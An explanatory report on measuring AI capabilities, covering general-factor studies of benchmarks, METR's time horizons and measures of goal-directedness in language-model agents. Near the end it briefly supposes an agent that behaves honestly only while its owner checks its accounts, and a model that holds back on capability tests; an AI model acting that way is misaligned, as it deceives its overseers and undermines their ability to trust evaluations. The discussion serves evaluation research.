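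An early study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three separate factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor in a much larger set of models. Later studies mostly agree with Ilić and Gignac, including Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026).

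| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 33% of the variation that tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | 39 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
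| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Krakauer and Zhu started with larger sets, of 39 models and 421 model configurations, but few of these had taken every test. The 2023 finding of three factors conflicts with the others less than it seems to. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a general ability could still underlie all three. Zhu adds that the number of factors a study finds depends partly on its statistical rule for when to stop looking for more.

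Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assigns each model one level of capability and each test one level of difficulty. A model's expected result on a test rises with its capability relative to the test's difficulty. Epoch AI also compared how different tests rank the same models, and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on another nearly as well when the tests are in different categories as when they are in the same one.

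### What the common factor can hide

Part of the common factor reflects the models' release dates. If you tested children aged 6 to 16 on spelling and the long jump, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both. Similarly, newer models do better at almost everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation that tests have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the size of the drop is very uncertain. Krakauer's figure fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A large common factor remained in both studies.

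Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for a common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the tasks, so developers who improve it improve performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Test scores would look similar in both worlds. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest. Models that score high on this factor tend to be good at operating computers and weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

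Krakauer goes further, arguing that models are becoming more specialized. On four tests, the main factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released since September 2024. The second group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend. Krakauer also found that after removing the general factor from five tests, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. This is weak evidence of specialization, because a similar average can appear without it. If five tests contribute about equally to a factor, what is left after removing it must add up to roughly zero for each model, so the leftover correlations will average about −0.25.

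A single score works quite well for choosing between models. Zhu took economic tests such as GDPval, hid the results of one test at a time, and tried to predict them from the other tests. The average score on the other tests explained 77 per cent of the differences between models, and three separate factors explained 81 per cent. This small gain disappeared with a different family of statistical methods.

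But these studies measure differences between models, not how much one model's abilities vary across tasks. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematical proofs and 10, 12 and 14, respectively, on negotiating with suppliers. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation between models. Yet every model is far better at proofs than at negotiating. A business owner could use a single score to choose among the three models, but would need separate scores to decide which jobs to give the chosen one.

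### Famous proofs and a tie with forecasters

Real models were about this uneven in 2026. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in optimization. Few if any people could have matched either result. In forecasting, by contrast, the best AI systems were only about as good as professionals. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, reports a statistical tie in which a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question more than the ten best bots.

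The contrast may exaggerate the difference in ability. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast, so even a much better forecaster might beat the professionals only narrowly. A mathematician can also discard many failed proofs and keep the one that works, but a forecaster can't check an answer until the event happens.

Models show a clearer weakness on other tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This works well for code and mathematics, but it is harder to do for choosing a research direction, because the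 choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known single number for the abilities of AI agents is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert takes on tasks that an agent would complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. The tasks are mostly in software. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

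*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last two figures imply a doubling roughly every three and a half months. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of about 16 hours.

These values are much less certain than the trend. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the hardest tasks. On 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 16-hour horizon anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. METR had already added much longer and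 more open-ended tasks on 20 November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

A model with a time horizon of 16 hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, so the figure doesn't mean that it can be trusted with work of that length. If its odds of success halve whenever the task becomes twice as long, it will succeed 80 per cent of the time on 4-hour tasks, and 95 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes or less. Marcus makes this point about reliability in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and adds that METR's graph covers only software. METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent success, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

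Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

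The horizon also depends on the mix of tasks. A model might complete 90 per cent of 16-hour programming tasks but only 10 per cent of equally long tasks that involve deciding what is worth building. With equal numbers of each, it would succeed half the time, the same as a model that completes 50 per cent of both. An employer could give the first model all the programming and none of the planning, but would need to check everything the second model did. Dhar and colleagues similarly point out that a system that fails only the easiest tasks can have the same average as one that fails only the hardest.

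METR's original tasks leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges, such as automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, and little need to save resources. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That seems too strong, since software is valuable work and scores on different kinds of tests correlate. But the horizon measures one kind of work, and the results on judgement suggest that progress on it doesn't carry over fully to other kinds.

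### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

A low score may mean that an agent lacks an ability, as this report has assumed so far, or that it has the ability and doesn't use it. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how strongly agents pursue goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps an observer predict what the system does.

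In their example, a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese to its left or right. The observer's hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese, but this doesn't settle how good it is at getting it. The observer therefore considers a range of predictions, from a mouse that moves at random to one that never misses, and keeps the one that fits best. For a single decision, the score is:

MEG = average of [ log P(action) − log(1/*n*) ]

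MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. P is the probability of the mouse's action under the best-fitting prediction, and *n* is the number of actions available. With natural logarithms, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes to it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour can be predicted perfectly from where the cheese is.

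The score doesn't change if someone doubles all the utilities, and it is zero for any goal the agent can't influence. It also falls when the goal becomes easier. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, the best possible agent's score dropped, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power similarly gives less credit for reaching a larger target.

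The result depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any agent that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so a language model would get a meaningless top score for the goal of writing whatever it wrote. If the mouse is looking for water but the observer didn't record where the water was, its score may be misleadingly low.

The measure also can't distinguish motivation from skill. A mouse with a blocked nose that always tries its best and finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets the same 0.19 as a mouse with a perfect nose that doesn't try one time in five.

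### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to make that separation. They define goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

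Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two of several blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 17 cm by using its abilities fully, but it reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measuring allows.

The experiments used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. There were four tasks:

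- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them with an inaccurate ruler.
- Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Work out such a division and build it, while some actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia appear as distractions.
- Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested the steps separately to find out what each model was capable of. For example, they asked a model for the height of a single block, or asked it to build a particular pair of towers. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each step as well as it had in isolation. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with 30 runs per setting.

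Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. The main problem was measurement. One reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, which is enough to confuse it with blocks of similar size, but the average of 16 readings is off by only about 0.2 cm. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then took only one reading of each and built a poor tower. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to order, but it did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build.

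Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly also on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait, at least on tasks with blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it didn't use its abilities fully.

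One objection is that combining several steps is a separate ability, which these models lacked. Everitt and colleagues answer that the models' written reasoning nearly always contained the right plan, and that the length of the text they had to keep track of didn't explain the drop. Their answer is fairly convincing for measurement, where a model only had to repeat an action it had already used. The models may also have been following another goal from their training, such as finishing quickly. All eight models are now old, and the study left out models trained to reason at length, so the size of the gap may be quite different today.

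### Reading capability from success

Repeated success in varied conditions is good evidence of capability, but a failure may only mean that the system didn't try hard enough. If the shop agent overpays for stock, it may be unable to compare suppliers, or it may be able to compare them but stop after the first quote. The owner can test this by giving it three quotes and asking only which is cheapest. If it does this well, requiring it to get three quotes before every order will probably help more than using a more capable model.

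Long tasks make the problem worse because small lapses add up. An agent that does each of ten steps properly 95 per cent of the time will complete the task only 60 per cent of the time, even if it is capable of every step. A time horizon therefore measures a mixture of what a model can do and how consistently it does it. Testing the steps separately only partly solves this, because a model that also holds back on those tests will seem to be doing its best.

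Success is also poor evidence of what an agent is trying to achieve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with bad goals may still find it useful to behave well. For example, a shop agent might keep honest accounts because it wants to, or because the owner checks them every Friday. The accounts will look the same in both cases until the owner stops checking.
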